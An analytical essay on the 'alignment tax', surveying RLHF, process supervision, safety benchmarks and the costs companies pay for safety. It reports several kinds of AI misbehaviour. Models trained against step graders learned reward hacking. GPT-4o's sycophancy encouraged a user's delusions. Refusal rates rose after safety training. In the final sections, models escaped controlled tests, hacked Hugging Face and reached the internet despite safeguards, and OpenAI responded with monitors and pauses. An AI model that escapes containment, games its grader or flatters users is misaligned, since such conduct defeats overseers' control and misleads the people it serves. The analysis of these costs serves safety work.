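A prompt of polite conversations had already made Anthropic's large models better at programming. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then tried RLHF on the company's models, which had 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that a reward model could learn what to avoid.

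Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven tests: MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, and three sets of school science questions. Small models did worse after RLHF, and the team called these losses severe "alignment taxes". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did about as well as their base versions when the prompt included solved examples, and better when it didn't. The team called these gains "alignment bonuses". TriviaQA was the only test on which the large models didn't improve.

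OpenAI had found nearly the opposite a month earlier, when its largest model lost the most under plain PPO. The choice of tests explains some of the difference. Anthropic's seven tests don't include SQuAD, DROP or translation, where InstructGPT had lost most. But both groups used HellaSwag, on which OpenAI's largest model lost 3 or 4 points while Anthropic's gained. OpenAI also fine-tuned its models on contractors' written answers first, which Anthropic did not do. Bai and colleagues warn that their feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better than small ones.

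Unlike many later experiments, this one measured harm as well as skill. Crowdworkers found it much easier to get bad behaviour out of models trained only to be helpful than out of models trained to be helpful and harmless. What the averages don't show is which half of the training raised the test scores, and the two halves conflict. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. The team also varied the weight λ on harmlessness in the reward model's training:

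$$L = L_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda L_{\text{harmless}}$$

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the smallest reward model and 1.5 percent in the largest. The test used reward models rather than assistants, but the result suggests that training for harmlessness lowers performance, though only slightly in large models, and that gains from training for helpfulness can hide the loss.

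### How the baseline sets the sign

The same team's programming results show that the sign of the tax can depend on how the model without RLHF is prompted. Bai and colleagues took models with extra training on Python and gave them the usual RLHF, which contained hardly any code. The largest model then did better on HumanEval, even after the team tried ten combinations of sampling settings for each version and kept the best, so the tax was negative. But the version without RLHF scored slightly higher still when its prompt contained a couple of code examples, which makes the tax positive by that comparison.

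An invented example has the same structure. Suppose an assistant trained to be helpful and harmless scores 66 on some test.

| Unaligned baseline | Baseline's score | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|
| Raw base model | 50 | −16 |
| Base model with a good prompt | 67 | 1 |
| Model trained only to be helpful | 70 | 4 |

Only the last comparison isolates any performance lost to harmlessness training. Bai and colleagues concluded that there is "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". That is convincing for base models but much less so for models trained only to be helpful.

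### Grading every step of a solution

The best-known claim of a negative tax came from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), which compared two ways to train a reward model for mathematics. In outcome supervision, a program checked only the final answer, and the reward model learned to predict whether a solution would pass. In process supervision, people marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake, and the reward model learned to predict those marks.

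A step grader produces many numbers for each solution, so the team multiplied them. If $p_i$ is the probability that step i is correct, the score of a solution with k steps is:

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.30 give 0.27, so a single doubtful step is enough to sink a solution. (The rule also slightly penalises long solutions.)

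The team evaluated the reward models by best-of-n selection on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition-style questions. A model fine-tuned from the base version of GPT-4 generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, each reward model selected the solution it scored highest, and a program checked that solution's final answer. The process-supervised model selected a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than a majority vote among the solutions, and it fell further behind the process-supervised model as the number of solutions increased.

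Some of the MATH problems may have been in GPT-4's training data, so the team also used 234 questions from exams too recent to be there, with 100 solutions to each. These are the percentages correct:

| Exam | Outcome supervision | Process supervision | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9 | 80.0 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 77.8 | 86.7 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 49.1 | 53.2 | 32.8 |
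| All | 63.8 | 72.9 | 61.3 |

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so comparing them didn't fully isolate the effect of process supervision. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were identical and only the labels differed, with the large step grader supplying the labels instead of people. Process supervision did better again, at every amount of data they tried. This is solid evidence that it works better for picking correct solutions to mathematics problems.

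*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) concludes that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax". OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), adds "at least in the math domain", and both say that nobody knows how far the result extends beyond math.

### The safety half of the claim

The 78.2 percent figure measures mathematical accuracy, so a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning would have counted as a success. Lightman and colleagues also argued that process supervision is safer, but they didn't test this. They reasoned that it rewards a line of thought that people have endorsed, whereas a model rewarded for outcomes might learn to get them in ways nobody wanted. They cited a 2022 experiment by Uesato and colleagues in which process supervision made models less likely to reach right answers through wrong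 reasoning. That is some evidence for their argument, but it concerns school mathematics and falls far short of showing that a system is less likely to deceive anyone.

The experiment also did not produce a more aligned model. The team deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the same model wrote the solutions in both cases, and the results compare only the two graders that chose among them.

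Process supervision also cost more to develop. It needed over a million marks from human labellers, of which the team used about 800,000, whereas a program can check final answers at almost no cost. Under the broader meaning of "alignment tax", the labelling is a cost of the safer method. Leike, who co-wrote the paper, had listed paying for human feedback among the development taxes. The running cost was the same for both methods, since both involved writing 1,860 solutions to each problem, which is far more expensive than writing one.

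In the main experiment, the outcome-supervised model performed worse than the process-supervised model despite having about ten times as much training data, so we can't assume that a developer could have caught up by spending the money on more outcome data.

### When the supervisor has to understand everything

Others think that supervising an AI's process would mean giving up a lot of capability. One commentator said that requiring a supervisor to understand everything a system is doing would be a "huge alignment tax" unless the supervisor is as capable as the system. But he didn't recommend judging a system purely by its results, which he thought was a well-known way to lose control of it. He added that organisations already give up much of what their most capable employees could do because managers insist on following their work, and that people might decide to accept the same loss with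 AI.

This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because the two use "tax" differently. OpenAI measured test scores on problems that its labellers could follow and had the correct final answers to. The commentator meant the competitive disadvantage of overseeing systems that can do things their supervisors can't follow. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about projects that are delayed by waiting for human reviewers, and MATH scores don't measure that delay.

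The phrase "process-based supervision" also has more than one meaning. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, an essay on a version of the idea for future AGI, describes a system that thinks without access to the internet or to people and then proposes a step. Auditors check some of the proposals before anyone carries them out. The system learns only from these audits and never from what happens in the world, so training can't reward it for quietly gaining power. The auditors need not understand the system's thinking, which may be five hours of brainstorming in a form nobody can read.

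The essay puts the alignment tax of this arrangement at "potentially infinite", meaning that such an AGI might be unable to do anything important. One drawback is that the system never learns whether its proposals worked. The estimate depends on a particular view of how AGI will be built, and the essay warns that it may not apply to language models. The estimate is consistent with OpenAI's mathematics results.

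### What developers of reasoning models did next

OpenAI hoped that a negative tax would encourage developers to adopt process supervision. DeepSeek tried process supervision early in its work on R1 and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the company's reasons. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. Using another model as the grader led to reward hacking, in which the model in training learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, and the grader then needed retraining.

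DeepSeek rewarded outcomes instead. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that for R1-Zero, the first version, fixed rules checked whether the answer matched the reference, whether code ran properly and whether the reasoning was in the required format. DeepSeek used models of human preference only in the last stage of training R1. R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, so relying on outcomes doesn't seem to have hurt its reasoning much.

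DeepSeek's experience doesn't refute the 2023 result, because DeepSeek used a step grader in reinforcement learning, which gives a model many opportunities to learn the grader's weaknesses. Lightman and colleagues used theirs only to choose among finished solutions, so the model had no such opportunity. But most developers would want to train with a grader, so the negative tax of 2023 may not exist in the setting where it would matter most.

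DeepSeek also accepted a small positive tax to make R1's reasoning easier to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero tended to mix languages and that adding a reward for using only one language slightly reduced performance.

In its public documents on o1, OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied using process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning. Some people still took o1 as proof that this method makes a model both safer and more capable. Even if OpenAI did use it, one company's choice wouldn't show what the rest of the industry did.

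Researchers still work on step graders, especially for proofs, which may have no final answer to check. But they have mostly looked for ways to avoid paying people for the labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. Math-Shepherd, an earlier method it describes, judges a step by how often solutions that continue from it turn out to be correct. A step can then score well because it tends to lead to the right answer, even if a person wouldn't approve of it. OpenAI's safety argument depended on human approval, so it doesn't apply to graders like this.

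Some step graders may barely judge the steps. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), four openly available graders gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions, which suggests that they were often grading the answer. The lowest score matters because it largely decides whether best-of-n selection picks a solution. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects, much as DeepSeek does, that a learned step grader brings back opportunities for cheating that automatic outcome checks had removed.

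### Would a safer and better method spread by itself?

The 2024 essay that made the general case for negative taxes was mainly about getting companies to adopt safety methods. It argued that commercial pressure toward more capable AI is so strong that the best safety methods would be ones companies would fall behind without, so nobody would have to force companies to use them. That would make a negative tax better than no tax, which removes a company's reason to refuse a safety method without giving it a reason to want one.

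Their main example was RLHF. GPT-4 is more useful than its base model and produces less dangerous text, and the leading companies all adopted RLHF because they would have fallen behind without it. They admitted that RLHF is far from perfect and probably won't work for much more capable systems. They hoped for better examples, such as AI designed to give weight to other people's interests, which customers might also trust more.

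Several readers objected that the example proves too little. One pointed out that a model that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so "useful" and "aligned" mean nearly the same thing in this context. As an example of a real tax, he described a base model that sometimes writes professional-level code with a deliberate, well-hidden security hole, and an aligned version that reliably writes beginner-level code without one.

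Another reader separated a method from its uses. A system that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it will probably act more effectively, but also checking whether the action is ethical takes a little longer, so the ethical check still has a small positive tax. Similarly, he doubted that RLHF would make a model less capable if the raters rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm. A third reader raised opportunity cost, arguing that a company whose model improved has still paid a tax if it could have gained more capability by spending the same money elsewhere.

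The essay's writers worried that this was turning into an argument about definitions. But the second objection has a consequence for the competitive cost that doesn't depend on wording. Let V be a system's value to its developer, after all costs:

$$\text{competitive cost} = V(\text{best unaligned alternative}) - V(\text{aligned system})$$

A method's alignment tax can be negative only while rivals haven't noticed the method, or if its profitable part doesn't work without its safe part. Otherwise, a careless developer can copy just the profitable part, and its system will be worth at least as much as the careful developer's. RLHF doesn't meet the second condition, since companies can train for helpfulness alone, but perhaps some future method will.

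A method that did pass would spread without coercion, as the essay's writers hoped, and would make careless developers' systems safer too. But another reader argued that even if alignment work improved capability on average, the first safe transformative AI could still be much harder to build than the first dangerous one. The writers agreed.

### Capability under another name

A company that benefits from calling its research "safety" has a reason to count ordinary improvements as safety progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety tests would allow this. They scored 26 chat models on twelve capability tests and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the models, so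 the team used it as each model's capability score.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated Spearman's correlation. With n models and no ties, if $d_i$ is the difference between model i's two ranks, the correlation is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 in capability and 1, 3, 2 and 4 in safety. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

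Two common measures of alignment with human preferences correlated closely with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so by this measure the two alignment tests look like more capability tests. The computing power used in training predicted the alignment scores about as well as capability did.

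OpenAI based its claim of a negative alignment tax on a 2023 experiment that used the MATH test. Ren and colleagues count MATH among their twelve tests of capability, so by their classification the experiment measured only a capability gain.

A correlation across 26 models of different sizes and makers shows that more capable models tend to do better on a safety test. It can't show that a particular training technique improved only capability, because the technique might raise safety well beyond what a model's capability would predict. Testing that requires two models that differ only in the technique.

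### Training on beneficial traits

OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of that kind. Two models started from the same point and received the same amount of reinforcement learning. One trained entirely on standard data. For the other, the team replaced 5 percent of that data with invented conversations about health, law, business and other subjects, and rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction.

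The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and related behaviour, by 9.1 points on average over all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and there was a significant loss on 3. On the 16 tests that used data from real users, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points. The team also compared the two models on capability and following instructions:

| Test | Standard training | With beneficial traits | Change in points | 95% interval |
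|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 | +2.2 to +7.1 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 | −1.1 to +10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 | +4.8 to +9.4 |
| Following instructions | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 | −3.5 to +5.9 |

All four scores rose, but the intervals for mathematics and instructions include zero, so those two results are inconclusive. The team concluded only that it found no evidence of lost capability. If the alignment tax is measured as a drop in benchmark scores, it is negative on science and software.

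This is better evidence than either earlier claim because the experiment measured both alignment and capability, and its baseline was what a developer could have done with the same computing power. It also partly addresses the suspicion of relabelling, because something in the reward mattered beyond extra practice with difficult conversations. The team trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, and that model did not improve significantly on a representative set of ten alignment and health tests. The model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven of them.

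The capability table compares only the first two models, though, so it doesn't show whether the reward or the new conversations raised the science and software scores. Some of the 53 tests measure the quality of medical answers, and a more capable model would probably give better ones anyway. Matching the computing power also doesn't account for the work of choosing fifteen traits and writing criteria for them.

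Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether the new model had just become more cautious. It refused 23.9 percent of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline. Refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team compared only questions both models had answered. But refusals in everyday conversations also rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent, or about one more in every 80 conversations. None of the four scores in the table includes this increase.

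## What does a benchmark score leave out of the cost of safety?

A test of a finished model can't measure the work that went into preparing its training, such as choosing the beneficial traits that OpenAI rewarded in 2026. Around the end of 2022, Leike gave rough figures for this kind of cost in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

### Money and months

Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost about 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. His guess covered computing, researchers' work, software for RLHF, and hiring and managing the people who gave feedback. The final training runs for the largest model used 1.8 percent as much computing as GPT-3, which would account for little more than a third of the cost even at the low end of his range.

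He thought most of this cost didn't depend on the model's size. If a model cost ten times as much as GPT-3 to develop and took the same effort to align, the share would fall to between 0.5 and 2 percent. But he expected companies to put larger teams on larger models, since a more expensive model justifies more alignment work.

A benchmark score also leaves out how long alignment takes. OpenAI needed about nine months to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. By the time of Leike's post, it could produce a fairly good model within three months, because it could reuse much of its data and code. Most of the steps have to be done in sequence, so they take what Yudkowsky called serial time.

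Leike warned that speeding up the same process won't help forever, because more capable models will eventually need different techniques. When a model does work that people struggle to judge, its developers will want AI systems to help them, and the tools for that were still under development. A company that has become very fast at RLHF might then face another long delay.

It's also hard to decide which costs to include. Leike suggests that the work of the whole alignment research community could count toward the development tax on AGI. But he wouldn't count the search for a permanent solution toward the tax on today's models, since they don't need one.

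### Buying back lost performance

Leike's proposal for converting lost performance into extra computing can be written as a formula. If a share f of tasks needs m times the usual computing, the tax is:

$$T = f(m-1)$$

By this formula, a very expensive precaution adds little to the average cost if it is rarely used. The essay *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, carefully vetted AI agents only for the most dangerous work, such as developing and deploying new frontier models. Companies already do something similar when they let a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else send requests. If 0.1 percent of actions need 100 times the usual computing, the tax is 0.001 × 99, or 9.9 percent.

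Dangerous actions are hard to recognise in advance. Suppose a company has to treat 1 percent of actions as dangerous to be sure of catching the 0.1 percent that are. The alignment tax is then 99 percent, so the system costs almost twice as much to run.

Extra computing can't recover every loss, either. Sampling more answers helps only if one of them is good and something can pick it out. If a model refuses a legitimate request every time, no number of samples will produce an answer, so the tax has no finite value in Leike's unit.

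Some safety methods don't change the model's training but add computation when it runs. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) describes a method for transferring alignment from one model to another during text generation. In the method's default setting, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 16.9 seconds per test prompt instead of 3.3. A faster setting took about twice the usual time and kept about 80 percent of the safety. A benchmark that scores only the answers would not measure how much longer customers wait in either case.

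### Paying a large tax for alignment research

Leike argued that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. These systems wouldn't have to win customers, and he thought people should share progress on alignment freely.

In one of his scenarios, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work. Without any tax, this work would cost 1 percent as much as developing the new system. A 1,000 percent tax adds ten times that amount, for a total of 11 percent. A hundredfold tax would make the alignment work about as expensive as the new system itself, so the result depends heavily on the 1 percent figure. The calculation also assumes that the tax stays roughly the same from one generation to the next, and the costs compound if it keeps rising.

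In his other scenario, the systems look for a single method that can align AI of any capability. The outcome then depends on whether humanity can provide all the resources needed to find it before it's too late. A tax on the research would change the outcome only if it pushed the resources needed beyond what humanity could provide in time.

Delay would still matter in both scenarios. If alignment research fell behind, people would have to slow or pause AI development, which Leike thought would be very hard to coordinate. Competition might also matter more than he allows. A company has a limited number of chips, and those it uses for alignment research aren't available for building its next product. In a close race, it would have a reason to limit both the delay and the chips it uses for alignment.

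### How the cost could change as AI improves

The largest gap in a present-day benchmark result may be that it concerns present-day AI. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats the tax as something that varies with a technology's capability. He measures capability and safety by the total investment in each, in a common unit such as dollars or months of research. The tax is then a ratio:

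$$t(C) = \frac{S(C)}{C}$$

C is the investment in capability so far, and S(C) is the investment in safety needed to avert the danger from a technology at that level. A 10 percent tax means that people must spend a tenth as much on safety as on capability. Actual spending on safety may be far lower.

Some problems have lasting solutions. Once builders know how to use fire-resistant materials, they can apply them to much larger buildings. In computer security, by contrast, new technology keeps giving attackers new opportunities, so the defenders' work never ends. These invented figures show how different the resulting taxes can be:

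| Investment in capability | Safety problem solved once | Problem that grows in proportion | Problem that grows faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) |
| 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| 10,000 | 20 (0.2%) | 500 (5%) | 10,000 (100%) |

The problem in the last column is the cheapest at the start and by far the most expensive at the end.

Real problems usually require both one-time work to find a solution and ongoing resources to apply it. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, for example, but using them still reduces efficiency slightly. Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax on a dangerous technology to rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level. The technology needs little safety work while it is weak and only routine precautions once it is mature. In between, people also have to pay for research into unsolved problems.

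He guesses that the height of this peak matters most for coordination, followed by how suddenly it arrives. A tax that never exceeded 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to pay, while one that reached 1,000 times the spending on capability would require very serious coordination. He thinks the peak will probably come when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, we can learn very little about it from InstructGPT's lost points on SQuAD.

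Cotton-Barratt's curves are illustrations and aren't based on data. He acknowledges that capability and safety aren't really single quantities, and that some safety work may be impossible to start until AI reaches a certain level. He adds that each level of acceptable risk has its own curve, and that these curves may lie far apart for a problem as poorly understood as AI safety. His model can't predict the tax, but it shows how the tax could be low now and high later. Leike expects current techniques to stop working, which is one reason to take that possibility seriously.

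### Precautions that always cost something

An alignment researcher argued in 2021 that any AGI project will face some choices between safety and capability. Testing is the simplest example. Some testing helps developers improve their system, so even a careless company would do it. Testing beyond that still reduces risk but takes people and computers away from building the next system. Human review and limits on internet access, which Yudkowsky had also listed, involve the same kind of choice.

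He concluded that nobody should reject a safety proposal just because it involves such a choice. He suggested asking whether an unsafe AI could do anything that the safe one couldn't do with any amount of extra time, money or computing. If so, the tax is infinite, and the next question is whether the safe AI could still do useful safety research. He would discard a proposal only if the tax were infinite and the safe AI couldn't do that research.

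Another researcher pointed out that a list of examples doesn't prove that every project will face one of these choices. He added that a project could avoid them only if more precautions were pointless, either because they couldn't catch the relevant problems or because everyone was certain the system was safe. If precautions couldn't catch the problems, cautious people would want to delay or cancel the release, which is also a cost. Certainty seems very unlikely for a new kind of system, so the argument is fairly convincing, at least for testing.

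### A low tax on a badly aligned model

A small drop in benchmark scores can mean that a method aligned a model without damaging it, or that the method did very little. For example, SafeChain preserved most of a reasoning model's skill, but the model still gave harmful answers far more often than it did with DirectRefusal.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by measuring the alignment tax at a fixed level of safety. An experimenter chooses a test for a kind of harm and a tolerable failure rate, trains the model until it meets that target, and measures how much capability it has lost. But the result is only as good as the safety test. If the test misses a kind of failure, nobody tries to correct it, so the measured tax excludes any capability that would be lost by doing so, and the model appears more aligned than it is.

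Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their InstructGPT models were "neither fully aligned nor fully safe". The models usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful, and when told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) argues more generally that RLHF adapts a model to a particular domain but doesn't guarantee safety.

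Training on people's preferences can even make a model less aligned. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model encouraged the idea. Lambert explains that this can happen when the preference data gives too much weight to supportive or confident answers and too little to accurate ones. Scores on a mathematics test might not change after such an update.

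Better tests can fill some of these gaps. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much less useful a model's answers to harmless requests become after safety training, and compares the loss across languages. This can reveal needless refusals that a reasoning test would miss. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) audits existing benchmarks on eight dimensions, including whether they reward a model for asking what an unclear request means. It concludes that they do too little to test alignment in systems that people use. Tests of a model's behaviour still leave out the salaries and delays that are part of the cost of safety.

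### What competition rewards

According to Leike, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, and would probably have preferred it even to base models that used much more computing. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for these customers' tasks, investing in alignment would give OpenAI more for its money than training larger models. A company that cared only about sales would have had good reason to use RLHF.

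The same company would have little reason to pay for precautions that its customers don't notice. Leike thought even a 10 percent performance tax might be too much in a competitive market, since customers can switch from one API model to another very easily. He added that monopolists would hesitate too, because a less capable product is worth less to customers and every day of delay loses sales. Months of extra testing may protect people who never use the product and so don't pay for it. Competition can therefore encourage the fine-tuning that researchers call alignment while discouraging other safety work.

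This also makes alignment spending a less reliable sign of concern for safety. Lambert notes that companies now use post-training for many goals besides the ones that inspired RLHF. Some people who advise public institutions on AI risk argue that alignment work that mainly makes AI more useful needs little outside support, because companies would do it anyway.

Whether a company adopts a precaution depends on more than price. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that shares its critics' concerns but has a rival close behind. This developer should choose whatever reduces risk most for a given cost, so cheaper methods let it reduce risk further. A developer under pressure from regulators or the public may instead choose measures that are easy to explain and verify, even if others would do more good for the same money. Redwood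 Research thinks both situations will occur as dangerous AI develops.

In a similar exchange, a reader told the researcher who made the 2021 argument that the lowest tax isn't necessarily best for society. The reader argued that governments need precautions they can check and enforce, and that the cost to a selfish company is secondary. The researcher agreed that checking matters, but replied that people comply more readily with a real tax of 0.1 percent than with one of 80 percent. Enforcement is never perfect, so a lower alignment tax should still help.

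### In defence of the narrower meaning

Researchers can measure a benchmark regression repeatedly and try to reduce it. Mixing old training text into RLHF and averaging weights both came from treating the tax as a number to bring down. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* builds the tax into training by replacing test scores with a quantity that the training program can calculate at each step, and limiting how much safety training may worsen that quantity. Salaries and delays are also costs of safety, but they can't be built into training this way.

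The researchers who introduced "alignment tax" as a term for lost benchmark scores did not claim that small losses made AI safe. Ouyang and colleagues cared about lost scores because of their effect on adoption, and wrote that their approach meant they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Askell and colleagues worried that progress on alignment might become "an excuse for carelessness" or persuade people that the problem was already solved.

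The broader cost has no agreed measure. Cotton-Barratt uses the ratio of safety investment to capability investment. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a mathematical model in which competitors divide their spending between safety and performance, so the tax is the performance they could have bought with the money they spent on safety. Redwood Research defines what a developer gives up in several ways. One is the speed of its progress, so a precaution might be equivalent to slowing all its staff and computers by 20 percent. Another is how well things would go if the AI weren't scheming (pretending to be aligned while pursuing its own goals).

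The same precautions can rank differently under these definitions. Suppose one precaution is an outside review that delays a company by a month, and another adds a large computing bill but no delay. The review is the larger tax if the company counts time, and the computing is the larger tax if it counts money. Researchers who want to compare twenty training methods have good reason to use test scores instead of either measure.

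### Did the narrower meaning hide anything?

Published definitions that subtract one test score from another leave out time and money, and they give the same result whether or not the model is safe. These omissions affected at least one conclusion, the OpenAI team's judgement that RLHF is a "low-tax" technique.

But the older meaning never disappeared. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike described the extra money and time alignment can take, less than a year after he co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of the race to build AGI, still describes the alignment tax as a "computational and temporal burden" that slows development.

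The narrower meaning could easily have misled people about how expensive safety is if they read that a method "eliminates the alignment tax" and didn't check which tax the researchers had measured. But none of these works documents a company or government that made a worse decision because of the confusion. Showing that would require internal records, or at least a survey of what decision-makers think the phrase means. A lack of slow and expensive precautions wouldn't show that the change in meaning was to blame, because competition would have discouraged them even if "alignment tax" had kept its original meaning.

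## Do AI companies pay the cost the term first named?

By their own accounts, AI companies sometimes bear the competitive cost. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing development for safety has competitive costs. It is much harder to find out how large those costs are, or how much of them a careless company would have avoided.

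### An image generator with stricter rules

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched in 2022, as an early example. Its safety restrictions made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, which Leike counts as a performance tax. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them.

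The argument about competition predicts this, but Leike warns that it is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. For example, people could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computers. To isolate the effect of the restrictions, OpenAI would have had to offer the same model with and without them to similar groups of customers. The effect of delaying a model is even harder to test, because a company can't both release the model and hold it back.

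### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic then checked its own records and reported three incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems during security tests.

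OpenAI explained its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), named after the model it was about to release. Anthropic did so in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also describes changes from before the incidents. In November, Anthropic announced a further delay, covered by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. These are the main decisions:

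| Company | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning tasks | About a month, from April | Tasks that rewarded cheating, and accidental training on models' reasoning |
| Anthropic | The usual work of about 150 product engineers, and most new features | From early April until early summer for most teams | Security risks were growing faster than its defences |
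| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra would be very good at hacking |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements had to be in place first |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | The incidents in security tests |
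| Anthropic | The start of pre-training for its next models | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better alignment, and better protection of the models' weights |

OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models again in September, after one got around security safeguards and reached the internet, as Lotz reports.

The three company posts never use the phrase "alignment tax", so applying it to these decisions is an interpretation. The decisions fit the older meaning well, since the companies gave up time and staff. None of the delays would appear as a lower benchmark score.

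These delays are shorter than Yudkowsky expected. If a careless company needed a year to build a model, a six-week delay would add about 12 percent to that time, and he had predicted at least 50 percent. But he was comparing whole projects, and these delays come on top of whatever safety work the companies were already doing.

The delays also stopped only part of each company's work. Fortune reports that OpenAI continued working on customer products during its pause. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research while it waits to start pre-training, and this research will make up for some but not all of the lost time.

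### The price of supervision

Some of OpenAI's new precautions closely resemble those Yudkowsky listed in 2017, such as keeping an AI away from the internet and inspecting its reasoning. OpenAI now isolates risky training work from the internet and runs automated monitors over its models' actions and reasoning. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

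OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It didn't say how much the delays had cost, but it did estimate the cost of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing used to run the models being monitored. If monitoring covers a share f of all the computing a company uses to run models, the total rises by:

$$T = 0.2f$$

If half of that computing needs monitoring, for example, the increase is 10 percent. Leike expressed a tax in a similar way, but he meant extra computing that restores lost performance, and monitoring doesn't improve a model's answers. The figure is unusually specific for a safety precaution, but OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between kinds of work, and it gives no value for f.

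Customers bear some of the burden too. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to hacking. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in software that uses the API, the task stops.

OpenAI also reported large improvements in safety. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. But the two models differ in many ways, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the delay.

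### Work that a careless company might do anyway

A lot of the work in 2026 counts only partly toward the competitive cost, because a careless company would have had its own reasons to do it.

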